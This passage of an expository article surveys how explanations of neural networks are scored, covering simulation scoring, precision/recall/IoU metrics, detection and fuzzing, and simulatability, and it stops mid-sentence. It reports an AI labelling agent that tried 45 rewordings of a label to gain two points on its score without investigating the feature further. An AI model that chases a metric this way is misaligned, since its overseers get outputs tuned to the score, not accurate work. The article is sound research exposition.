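# Scoring explanations of neural network behaviour: fit, simplicity, faithfulness and padding

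## What is being scored when an explanation of a neural network is scored?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The best-known examples are language models, which read text and predict the words that follow. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are good. Because no programmer writes the rules it follows, the finished network comes with no description of how it works. Interpretability research tries to supply one. Some explanations are sentences in ordinary language, such as "this part responds to legal text". Others are mechanistic, meaning they identify which internal parts produce a behaviour and what each part contributes. Both kinds can be wrong, so researchers score them. These scores measure several properties, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on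 another.

### Activations, units and circuits

When a neural network processes an input, each of its parts produces a number or a list of numbers, called an activation. A neuron produces one number for each token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers say it fires when that number rises above zero or some other threshold. A layer produces hundreds or thousands of numbers at once, which a person can't interpret just by reading them.

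Neurons are hard to explain because many of them respond to several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. The case against explaining neurons directly may be weaker than it looked, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with one common class of neurons as with autoencoder features. A unit, such as a neuron or a feature, is any part of a network whose activation is a single number. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections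 that a researcher claims carries out a given task.

GPT-4's natural-language explanation of one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an earlier OpenAI language model, was just "days of the week". In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the neuron on new sentences. It fired on "Wednesday" in one but not on "Thursday" in another.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a mechanistic explanation of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this chain.

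### Four things to explain, four tests

An input-based explanation describes when a unit fires. To test it, an experimenter compares the unit's activations on texts that match the description and texts that do not. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five matching and five non-matching sentences, and accepted the description if the matching ones produced the higher average activation. This test is lenient enough that a vague description can pass it. Stricter measures compare predicted and actual activations text by text.

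An output-based explanation describes what a unit causes. Testing one requires changing the unit's activation and observing how the output changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues forced a feature to a high value and generated text, did the same with two randomly chosen features, and asked a judge model which of the three batches of text matched the description. Input-based and output-based explanations can differ for the same unit. One of their features fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, yet amplifying it promotes the concept of war. The two are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a reader could not infer either one from the other. Across the models in the study, descriptions written from activating texts generally scored higher on the input test, and descriptions written from promoted words scored higher on the output test, often by wide margins.

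Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between information that a neuron encodes and information that the model uses. A neuron may fire reliably on years while the model works out next year's date in some other way. They looked for causal effects behind GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons and found little or none, even though they had picked neurons whose explanations GPT-4 had scored highly.

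A third kind of explanation describes the content of one activation, a list of numbers from a single moment, and doesn't cover how any unit behaves in general. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. They score the pair by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect recovery. A separate check compares each statement in the description with the text that produced the activation. The two measures can give different results. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions and still help rebuild the activation because the theme is right.

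Finally, an explanation can address why a model gave a particular output. If the explanation is a circuit, researchers again test it by intervening. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation is the model's own written account, an experimenter can insert a word that changes the answer and check whether the account mentions it. Another option is to measure simulatability, which is how much the account improves an observer's predictions of the model's outputs.

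### Fit, simplicity and faithfulness

Fit is how closely an explanation's predictions match what the network does. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write it as P(x | E), the probability of the observed data x if explanation E were correct. They distinguish this from the same probability for data observed only after the explanation was proposed, because it is easier to match data that have already been observed.

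Simplicity is how little information an explanation needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to measure it: the number of entities the explanation posits, its length in bits given what the reader already knows, and the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

Faithfulness, in the broad sense, is whether what an explanation says about the network's computation is true.

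An explanation can be simple and fit the data perfectly without being faithful to the network. Suppose that a small network sorts a town hall's incoming letters, and a researcher wants to label one of its units. The researcher reads two hundred letters, sees that the unit fired on every letter about tax and on no others, and writes "fires on letters about tax". The label is short and fits those letters perfectly. But the unit responds to a slash between two digits, which appears in the reference number, such as 24/117, that the tax office prints on everything it sends. A library notice about loan 88/204 will also make the unit fire, and a tax letter without a reference number will not. The two hundred letters could not have exposed the mistake, because every tax letter among them contained such a slash and no other letter did.

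A researcher could explain a unit by printing out every weight in the network and every sum it computes. That account predicts each activation exactly and is true at every step, but it is as long as the network itself, and nobody who reads it learns what the unit responds to. The explanation "fires on a slash between two digits" is short, fits the activations and is true.

The first researcher's error can have consequences. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words fits the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well. If "doctor" is correct, the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, but if "male" is correct, it only expresses the person's gender. More texts of the same kind cannot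 show which label is correct, but a single text about a man who is not a doctor might.

Real features can be mislabelled in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues found one that fires on certain academic citations, and anyone who saw only those examples might have labelled it "journal references". The feature is actually used to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

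The second researcher's problem also arises in practice. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Dallas example, which draws a graph of the features active on one prompt and the influences between them. Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers simplify it again by hand to produce the readable diagrams they publish. Each cut makes the explanation simpler but worsens its fit, and the cuts made by hand also depend on the researchers' judgement about what matters.

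### What counts as faithful

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a sharper definition for mechanistic explanations. They start from the view that a network's internal computation is already an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. An explanation E is "explanatorily faithful" to a model M, over a distribution of inputs D, to the extent that the intermediate activations sᵢ that E gives for each layer i closely match the model's own activations xᵢ on inputs from D. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Two programs that sort a list by different methods always return the same result, so each is a behaviourally faithful account of the other, but neither describes how the other works.

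The definition suits explanations detailed enough to run as a program. Most natural-language explanations are not, and for them it is more an ideal than a test. A label such as "days of the week", for example, provides no layer-by-layer activations to compare. The definition also leaves open what counts as "closely". Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, since in their view one can interpret a network only to a chosen level of precision, using a chosen measure of it.

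Faithfulness therefore comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already argued this in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reasoning that every explanation approximates the model and so loses information. In the town hall example, only the complete printout would lose no information.

Jacovi and Goldberg were mainly concerned with a different confusion, between faithfulness and plausibility. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. They argue that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would not need it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make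 better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The features that Lindsey and colleagues traced work differently. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes that its last digit is 5, and the two combine to give 95. The schoolbook method is the more plausible explanation. The traced account is uncertain too, because it comes from a simplified stand-in for the model and the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

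In practice, researchers use "faithfulness" for whatever they can measure. In the work surveyed in Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), and in related papers, some measures test the words an explanation highlights. They record how far the model's confidence falls when those words are deleted (comprehensiveness), or how well the prediction survives when only those words remain (sufficiency). Others check whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, or whether written reasoning acknowledges a planted hint. Still others measure how far the answer shifts when experimenters alter that reasoning or make the model unlearn a step of it, or how well the reasoning corresponds to internal features or circuits. Ameisen and colleagues use the word for how similarly a model and its simplified stand-in respond to the same disturbance.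 *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses it for whether each claim is true of one activation, regardless of what the model does with that activation later. These measures are not interchangeable. When Sun trained models to do better on one measure of faithful reasoning at a time, the gains did not consistently carry over to the others.

### Scores as filters and as targets

This matters more because there are too many explanations for people to read and judge one by one. Nearly all machine-written explanations will only ever be checked by a score. GPT-4 wrote explanations for 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and the largest set of features that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains 30 million features. At one minute per feature, a person working without sleep would need 57 years to get through that set.

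Scores also shape the explanations. One pipeline that Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined writes several descriptions of each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. This selection improved the property that the score measured, raising the pass rate on the input test from 85.6% to 89.8%. On the output test, the selected descriptions still did worse than those from methods based on what the neuron promotes. If a score averages over separate claims, an easier way to raise it is padding, which means adding claims that the rest of the explanation already implies.

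Training applies the same pressure more strongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward their describing model for text from which the other model can rebuild the activation, and they note that nothing in this reward explicitly favours faithful or even readable text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models. As reconstruction improved, a separate reader became better at answering questions from the explanations, but writing defects and claims without support in the source text also became more common. An index combining these two problems correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96 in the three models. Any two quantities that rise throughout training will correlate strongly, so these figures do not prove that better reconstruction causes more unsupported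 claims, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether the two must go together. But the figures do show that a rising reconstruction score cannot be taken as a sign that the claims are becoming more accurate.

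## How well does a short description predict when a unit fires?

Researchers usually score a short label, such as "days of the week", by checking whether a reader who has only the label can predict the unit's activations. They first run a large collection of texts or images through the network and record how strongly the unit responds to each. A person or a language model studies some of those inputs and writes the label. A second reader, now almost always a language model, reads the label and predicts how the unit will respond to other inputs. The researchers then compare the predictions with the recorded activations. The score depends heavily on which inputs the second reader sees and which formula the researchers use for the comparison.

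### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this procedure to every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 played both readers. As Atkinson and Feucht recount in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), it wrote each label from the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most. Then, as the "simulator", it read the label and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of the test texts. The score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations:

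r = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, cᵢ is the predicted one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list of n numbers. The score is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The predictions don't need to match the scale of the real activations, since halving them all would leave the score unchanged.

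Most labels were poor predictors of when a neuron fired. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues later put the number at 1,700, or 0.6%. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores also fell steeply when the researchers tried to explain larger models.

The choice to explain individual neurons may be part of the problem. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for weighted combinations of neurons that would be easier to label, and these scored 0.718 on average. The search adjusted each combination to raise its score, so a high average was expected, but it still shows that the layer contains combinations whose activity a short label can predict.

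Correlation doesn't measure whether the neuron's activation matters to the model, so Bills and colleagues devised a second score. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model ran and measured how much its next-token predictions shifted. They then divided this by the shift caused by fixing the neuron at its average value. The score is one minus that ratio. It is 1 if the simulated values leave the predictions unchanged and 0 if they shift the predictions as much as the average value does. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

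Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample of texts may include none that activate the neuron being scored. Correlation scores therefore usually use top-and-random sampling, which mixes the texts that activate the neuron most with texts drawn at random. The scores that Huang and colleagues examined used five of each.

### Labels that are too broad and too narrow

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They took each label to mean that the neuron fires on everything the label describes and on nothing else, and they built a separate set of sentences to test each part of that claim.

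To find labels that were too broad, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the label, put each into a sentence and checked whether the neuron fired. To find labels that were too narrow, they searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the things its label described (precision), and the label covered only 50% of the things that made the neuron fire (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. One neuron that supposedly responded to four-digit years did not fire on "2003" in a sentence about a re-entry, but did fire in a sentence about revamping a website.

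Across the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score. A weak correlation is partly expected, because every label in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1. But within this top-scoring group, a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label predicts is wrong. The label is right about the five texts that activate the neuron most, because they all contain "2000". The mistake can affect the score only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

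Ambiguous wording also makes some labels hard to score consistently. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to", and many had the form "a general thing, specifically a narrower thing". Two careful readers could disagree about whether a neuron labelled "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" should fire on a question mark, and so give the label different scores. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so their error rates do not reflect this problem.

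Huang and colleagues tested for causal effects by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose a neuron is labelled "years". An experimenter could run the model on "The year after 2000 is", copy the neuron's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They made such swaps on groups of neurons whose labels concerned numbers, verbs, times and places. For every concept except numbers, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 scores worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better, so the model contained useful neurons whose labels did not identify them as such.

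### Recall, precision and overlap

Researchers have tested labels against activations in many other ways, and their results are hard to compare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that nearly all of these methods fit one framework, NeuronEval, in which a metric is a formula that compares two lists of numbers. The activation vector a holds the unit's activation on each input in a test set. The concept vector c records how strongly the label's concept is present in each of those inputs. The entries of c might come from human raters, an existing labelled dataset or a language model's predictions.

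Correlation can use the two lists as they stand. Other metrics first turn them into ones and zeros, which the framework writes as B(a) and B(c). An entry of B(a) is 1 if the activation is high, for instance among the top few per cent, and an entry of B(c) is 1 if the concept is present. The product B(a)·B(c) counts the inputs where both are 1, while ‖B(a)‖ and ‖B(c)‖ count the ones in each list. Three common metrics are then:

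Recall = B(a)·B(c) / ‖B(a)‖

Precision = B(a)·B(c) / ‖B(c)‖

IoU = B(a)·B(c) / (‖B(a)‖ + ‖B(c)‖ − B(a)·B(c))

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and show the concept, divided by the number that do at least one.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

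| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

The label "dog" has a recall of 0.67 because two of the three images that activate the neuron show dogs, and a precision of 1 because both dog images activate it. "Animal" has a recall of 1 because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its precision is only 0.5 because three of the six animal images do not activate it. "Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, so only IoU scores it above every other label.

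"Pet" also has the highest correlation, at 1, compared with 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". All six images show animals, so the label "animal" cannot predict any difference between them. Its correlation is undefined because the concept vector's standard deviation is zero.

The framework also reveals a weakness in a very common kind of human study, in which researchers show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, because people don't see images that fit the label but don't activate the unit. For a unit that responds to pets, the label "animal" would therefore score as well as "pet".

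### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests that any metric should pass. Each test starts with a correct label for a unit and makes it worse, so the score should fall. The Missing Labels Test makes the concept too narrow by deleting each of its positive entries with a probability of one half. The Extra Labels Test makes it too broad by marking random inputs as positive until the concept is about twice as common. The researchers counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

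The tests covered real units from vision and language models in eight settings, and simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell more than 90% of the time in every case. Five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages first. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. The table gives results on real units for these five metrics and for some that failed.

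| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% |

Recall can never fall when a label becomes broader, which is why it scores zero in the last column. Most of the other failures happen because units fire rarely. If a unit fires on 10 texts out of 10,000, and a label that matched exactly those 10 is broadened to match 10 more, accuracy (the share of texts the label gets right) falls only from 1 to 0.999, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. When the simulated units fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall detected the extra labels. Sparse-autoencoder features usually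 fire much less often, because training pushes most of them to be inactive on any given input.

Top-and-random sampling can make even a good metric fail. Correlation passed both tests on a uniform sample but failed when the researchers took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. Half of that sample came from inputs on which a broad label is bound to be right, and the other half was too small to contain many of the label's mistakes. This is the "2000 and 2001" problem again, and Oikarinen and colleagues think it explains why labels with high GPT-4 scores did so poorly when Huang and colleagues tested them.

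Some methods are biased towards narrow labels instead. When a language model writes the matching texts, as in the input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, a label that covers only part of what the unit does will pass easily. For example, "Wednesday" would pass for a unit that responds to all days of the week.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues added a harder one. They used neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, which each stand for one class. In ten such set-ups, some with images and some with text, they scored every pairing of neuron and label and measured how consistently each metric ranked the right pairings above the wrong ones. A perfect metric would get 1 and a random one about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. Recall got 0.67 and top-and-random correlation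 0.66. Precision, which had failed the Missing Labels Test, nearly matched F1, at 0.80 against 0.81. Units with a known function are the easiest to label, so these results are weaker evidence about the messier units inside a network, where there may be no single right answer.

### Asking people about the full range

Correlation over a representative sample may be the best of these scores, but not everyone uses it, partly because it is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that paying people to check one label against a standard set of 50,000 images would cost about $600, and uses two statistical techniques to reduce that cost.

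The first improvement is in how images are chosen. SigLIP, a vision model that needs little compute, guesses which images show the concept, and the researchers sample more heavily from those likely to affect the correlation. Images that were more likely to be picked count for less in the final score, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Top-and-random sampling also favours some inputs but doesn't correct for it. The new sample also includes images that seem to show the concept but don't activate the neuron, which reveal when a label is too broad.

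The second technique accounts for mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. Instead of taking a majority vote, it uses the ratings to calculate the probability that a concept is present. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of images and two of three raters say they see it. A majority vote would count it as present, but because the concept is rare and the raters are often wrong, the probability that it is there is only about 15%. If all three say yes, the probability is about 66%. Together, the two techniques reduced the cost about fortyfold, and the researchers scored 1,000 neuron-label pairs for $2,160.

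The labels came from five methods, applied to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. None of the methods did well. Linear Explanations, from Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), did best, with an average correlation of 0.21. Two simpler methods, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, scored 0.15 and 0.13. The two methods that rely on large language models came last. MAIA, an agent that designs its own experiments on a neuron, scored 0.11, and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.10. The researchers think these two methods produce labels that are too specific because they focus on the highest activations. Linear Explanations was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations.

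The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the ranking of the methods. *Beyond Top Activations* combined human ratings with SigLIP's predictions to estimate whether a concept was present. This could favour Linear Explanations, which also uses SigLIP to find its labels. Without SigLIP's predictions in this step, the average for Linear Explanations drops to about 0.11. It is still ahead, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is no longer statistically significant. With or without SigLIP's predictions, a single short label predicts very little of what these neurons do.

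Longer descriptions can predict better. In an automated version of the test, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 on one of the classifiers with one concept per neuron and 0.38 when it could combine several, usually four or five. The vision neurons may also be unusually hard to label. The researchers expect language-model methods to do better on sparse-autoencoder features, which more often represent a single concept.

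### Detection and fuzzing

Sparse-autoencoder features are the units most researchers now want to label, and there are millions of them. Simulation is too slow for that many because the model must predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced simulation with easier questions. They reasoned that because a feature is inactive on almost all text, most of the useful information in a label is about whether the feature will fire at all.

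In their pipeline, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 excerpts that activate a feature, each 32 tokens long, and writes a label. Another copy of the model then scores the label. In detection, the scorer reads the label and five shuffled excerpts and identifies which of them activate the feature. If the label is about positions in American football, for instance, the scorer should select an excerpt about a tight end but not one about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, some words in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature fires on those words. It should answer no for an excerpt about coaches in which "about" and "men" are marked.

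EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, described an early version in July 2024. To make an incorrect fuzzing example, it took an excerpt that activated the feature and marked random words on which the feature did not activate. In the later study, the researchers tested each label on 100 activating excerpts and 100 non-activating ones. They drew ten of the activating excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The score is the share of correct answers. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51, close to chance. The median for real labels was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

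With Llama as the scorer, detection costs about $590 for 100,000 features and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. The savings are greater with commercial models that do not provide the probabilities that this form of simulation requires.

Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores. Detection and simulation agreed less, at 0.44. This makes sense because simulation and fuzzing both depend on finding the right word, while detection depends only on recognising the right kind of text. When people rated how well 81 labels described the activating text, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

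Disagreements between scoring methods can be useful. One label, for verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognise such verbs when they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection because they appear in nearly every text. Another label, for web addresses containing a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily tell a marked address from a marked word of ordinary prose, but the simulator had to predict which part of the address made the feature fire.

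Testing the whole activation range also showed that a label can miss some of what a feature fires on when the labelling model is given only the strongest examples. One feature's top activations produced a label about the concept of a buffer, which scored 0.74 on detection. A sample from the whole range showed that the feature also fired on words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the revised label scored 0.93. But a wider sample can also hide the pattern. For a feature about food, the top examples produced a clear label that scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

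Detection still has the weakness that made balanced accuracy fail the Extra Labels Test, because the share of right answers equals balanced accuracy when half of the excerpts activate the feature. Suppose a label leads the scorer to accept 90% of activating excerpts and wrongly accept 5% of the rest. Its detection score would be 0.925. But most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the excerpts the label picked out from ordinary text would activate the feature.

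Random non-activating excerpts also make the test too easy. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but random excerpts rarely contain "stop" in other contexts, so the error rarely lowers the label's score. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing each label on excerpts that activate similar features instead. Earlier studies they cite found that many labels did not distinguish a feature from similar ones.

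### When experts score below the machine

Paulo and colleagues released their pipeline as a software library, Delphi, which has become a standard way to label features. Parkhamchuk and Payne read 50 of its labels for features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the inputs to features that are better understood by their effect on the output. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or far too long, including one that used 89 words for something a person could say in 14.

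They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 to write better labels. It could look at weak as well as strong activations, write its own test sentences, try to disprove its current hypothesis, and amplify a feature to see how the output changed. They also asked human interpretability experts to write labels using the same sorts of evidence. All three sets of labels covered the same 27 features and went through the same tests. The embedding score in the table comes from a small model that checks whether activating excerpts are closer in meaning to the label than other excerpts are.

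| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent roughly matched Delphi and cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. The experts had the best label for only one feature. Their embedding scores were almost as good as the others', and nearly all of the gap came from the two tests in which a language model has to apply the label.

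Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that no method can do much better. They think many features have no simple description. Some of their data support this. The best available label averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounts for at least half of the total activation, but 76.7% for features where no token accounts for even a tenth.

But the experts' results are poor evidence for a ceiling. Good labels held back by a ceiling should score just below it, and the experts' labels averaged more than 15 points below. Delphi and the agent hadn't reached a ceiling either, since a simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat them both.

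One feature suggests a different explanation. Delphi's label was just the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase makes the feature fire, scored 59%. The content of the labels probably doesn't explain this gap. Both fit any text that contains "so far", so a careful reader should give the same answers for almost every excerpt. Even if the two additional phrases were mistakes, they are too rare in random text to lower the score by 38 points. More likely, the scorer, also Claude Haiku 4.5, handled the longer label badly.

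So detection and fuzzing measure how well a particular model can use a label to sort texts, which depends on the label's phrasing as well as its accuracy. The experts had tried to cover weak activations, state exceptions and mention effects on the output, all of which make a label harder to apply. One expert worked out that a feature predicts words to do with applications, but that label scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the text before those words.

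The agent's behaviour suggests the same thing. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then tried 45 rewordings of the label to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. It rarely amplified features because the results did not improve its scores, even though amplification was its best tool for finding effects on the output. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's.

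These results don't prove that the experts' labels were more accurate. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by their own criteria, but they report no independent test across the 27 features, and a stronger scorer might have handled the qualifications. Human labels also don't always score lower than models' labels. In 2023, OpenAI found that people wrote better labels than GPT-4, and Paulo and colleagues found that human labels scored about the same as those from Llama and Claude. A short program could settle some of the disagreement without a language model by searching for "so far", "thus far" and "to date" exactly as the expert's label describes, much as Huang and colleagues used a program to check labels about spelling. If the expert's label then did as well as Delphi's, the scorer's error would account for the 38 points.

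## Does an explanation help an observer predict what the model will do next?

Knowing when one unit fires is rarely enough to predict the whole model's answer. Researchers often score explanations of a model's answers by measuring simulatability. An observer predicts how the model will answer a new question, first without the explanation and then with it, and the score is how much the prediction improves. The observer can be a person but is now usually another language model. The test works for any explanation the observer can read, including those that models write about their own answers.

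*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. In explaining this, GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time there, while Claude cited a combination of low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a second employee, who had more education and longer service. All five observer models in the study correctly predicted each model's answer about the second employee when they had that model's own explanation, and predicted it incorrectly when they had the other model's.

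### Calculating the gain

Let A₀ be the share of new questions on which the observer predicts the model's answer correctly without the explanation, and A₁ the share with it. Both times, the observer sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question. Mayne and colleagues calculate two scores:

Simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

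Suppose an observer predicts 70 out of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them, a gain of 9 percentage points. The observer had 30 wrong predictions to fix, so NSG is 9/30, or 30%. Both figures are net, so the explanations might have corrected 12 predictions and spoiled 3. An NSG of 100% would mean that every prediction became correct, and a negative NSG means that the observer did better without the explanations.

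Mayne and colleagues took the subtraction from Hase, Zhang and colleagues' *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). With it, an explanation gets no credit for answers the observer would have guessed anyway. The division makes the score fairer to models that are already easy to predict, and it can change how models rank. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised the observer's accuracy by 8.1 points, and Gemini 3 Flash's raised it by 7.8. But Flash was easier to predict without explanations, so its NSG was higher, at 30.8% against 28.4%.

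### ALMANACS

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a fully automated simulatability test, and its results were discouraging. It uses yes/no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and sycophancy. It avoids questions with objectively correct answers, because an "explanation" that taught calculus, for example, would help an observer predict a competent model's answers to calculus questions without revealing anything about the model.

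Each question came from a template, which was a short scenario with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. The researchers kept some phrases out of the training questions, so the test questions contained unfamiliar phrases as well as new combinations of familiar ones. They wanted to stop the observer from succeeding merely by interpolating between answers it had already seen.

The observer was GPT-4. For each test question, it read the ten most similar training questions and the model's probability of answering yes to each. In the explanation conditions, it also read an explanation of each of those ten answers, but never one for the test question. The main score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's real probability of answering yes, y, and the observer's prediction, ŷ:

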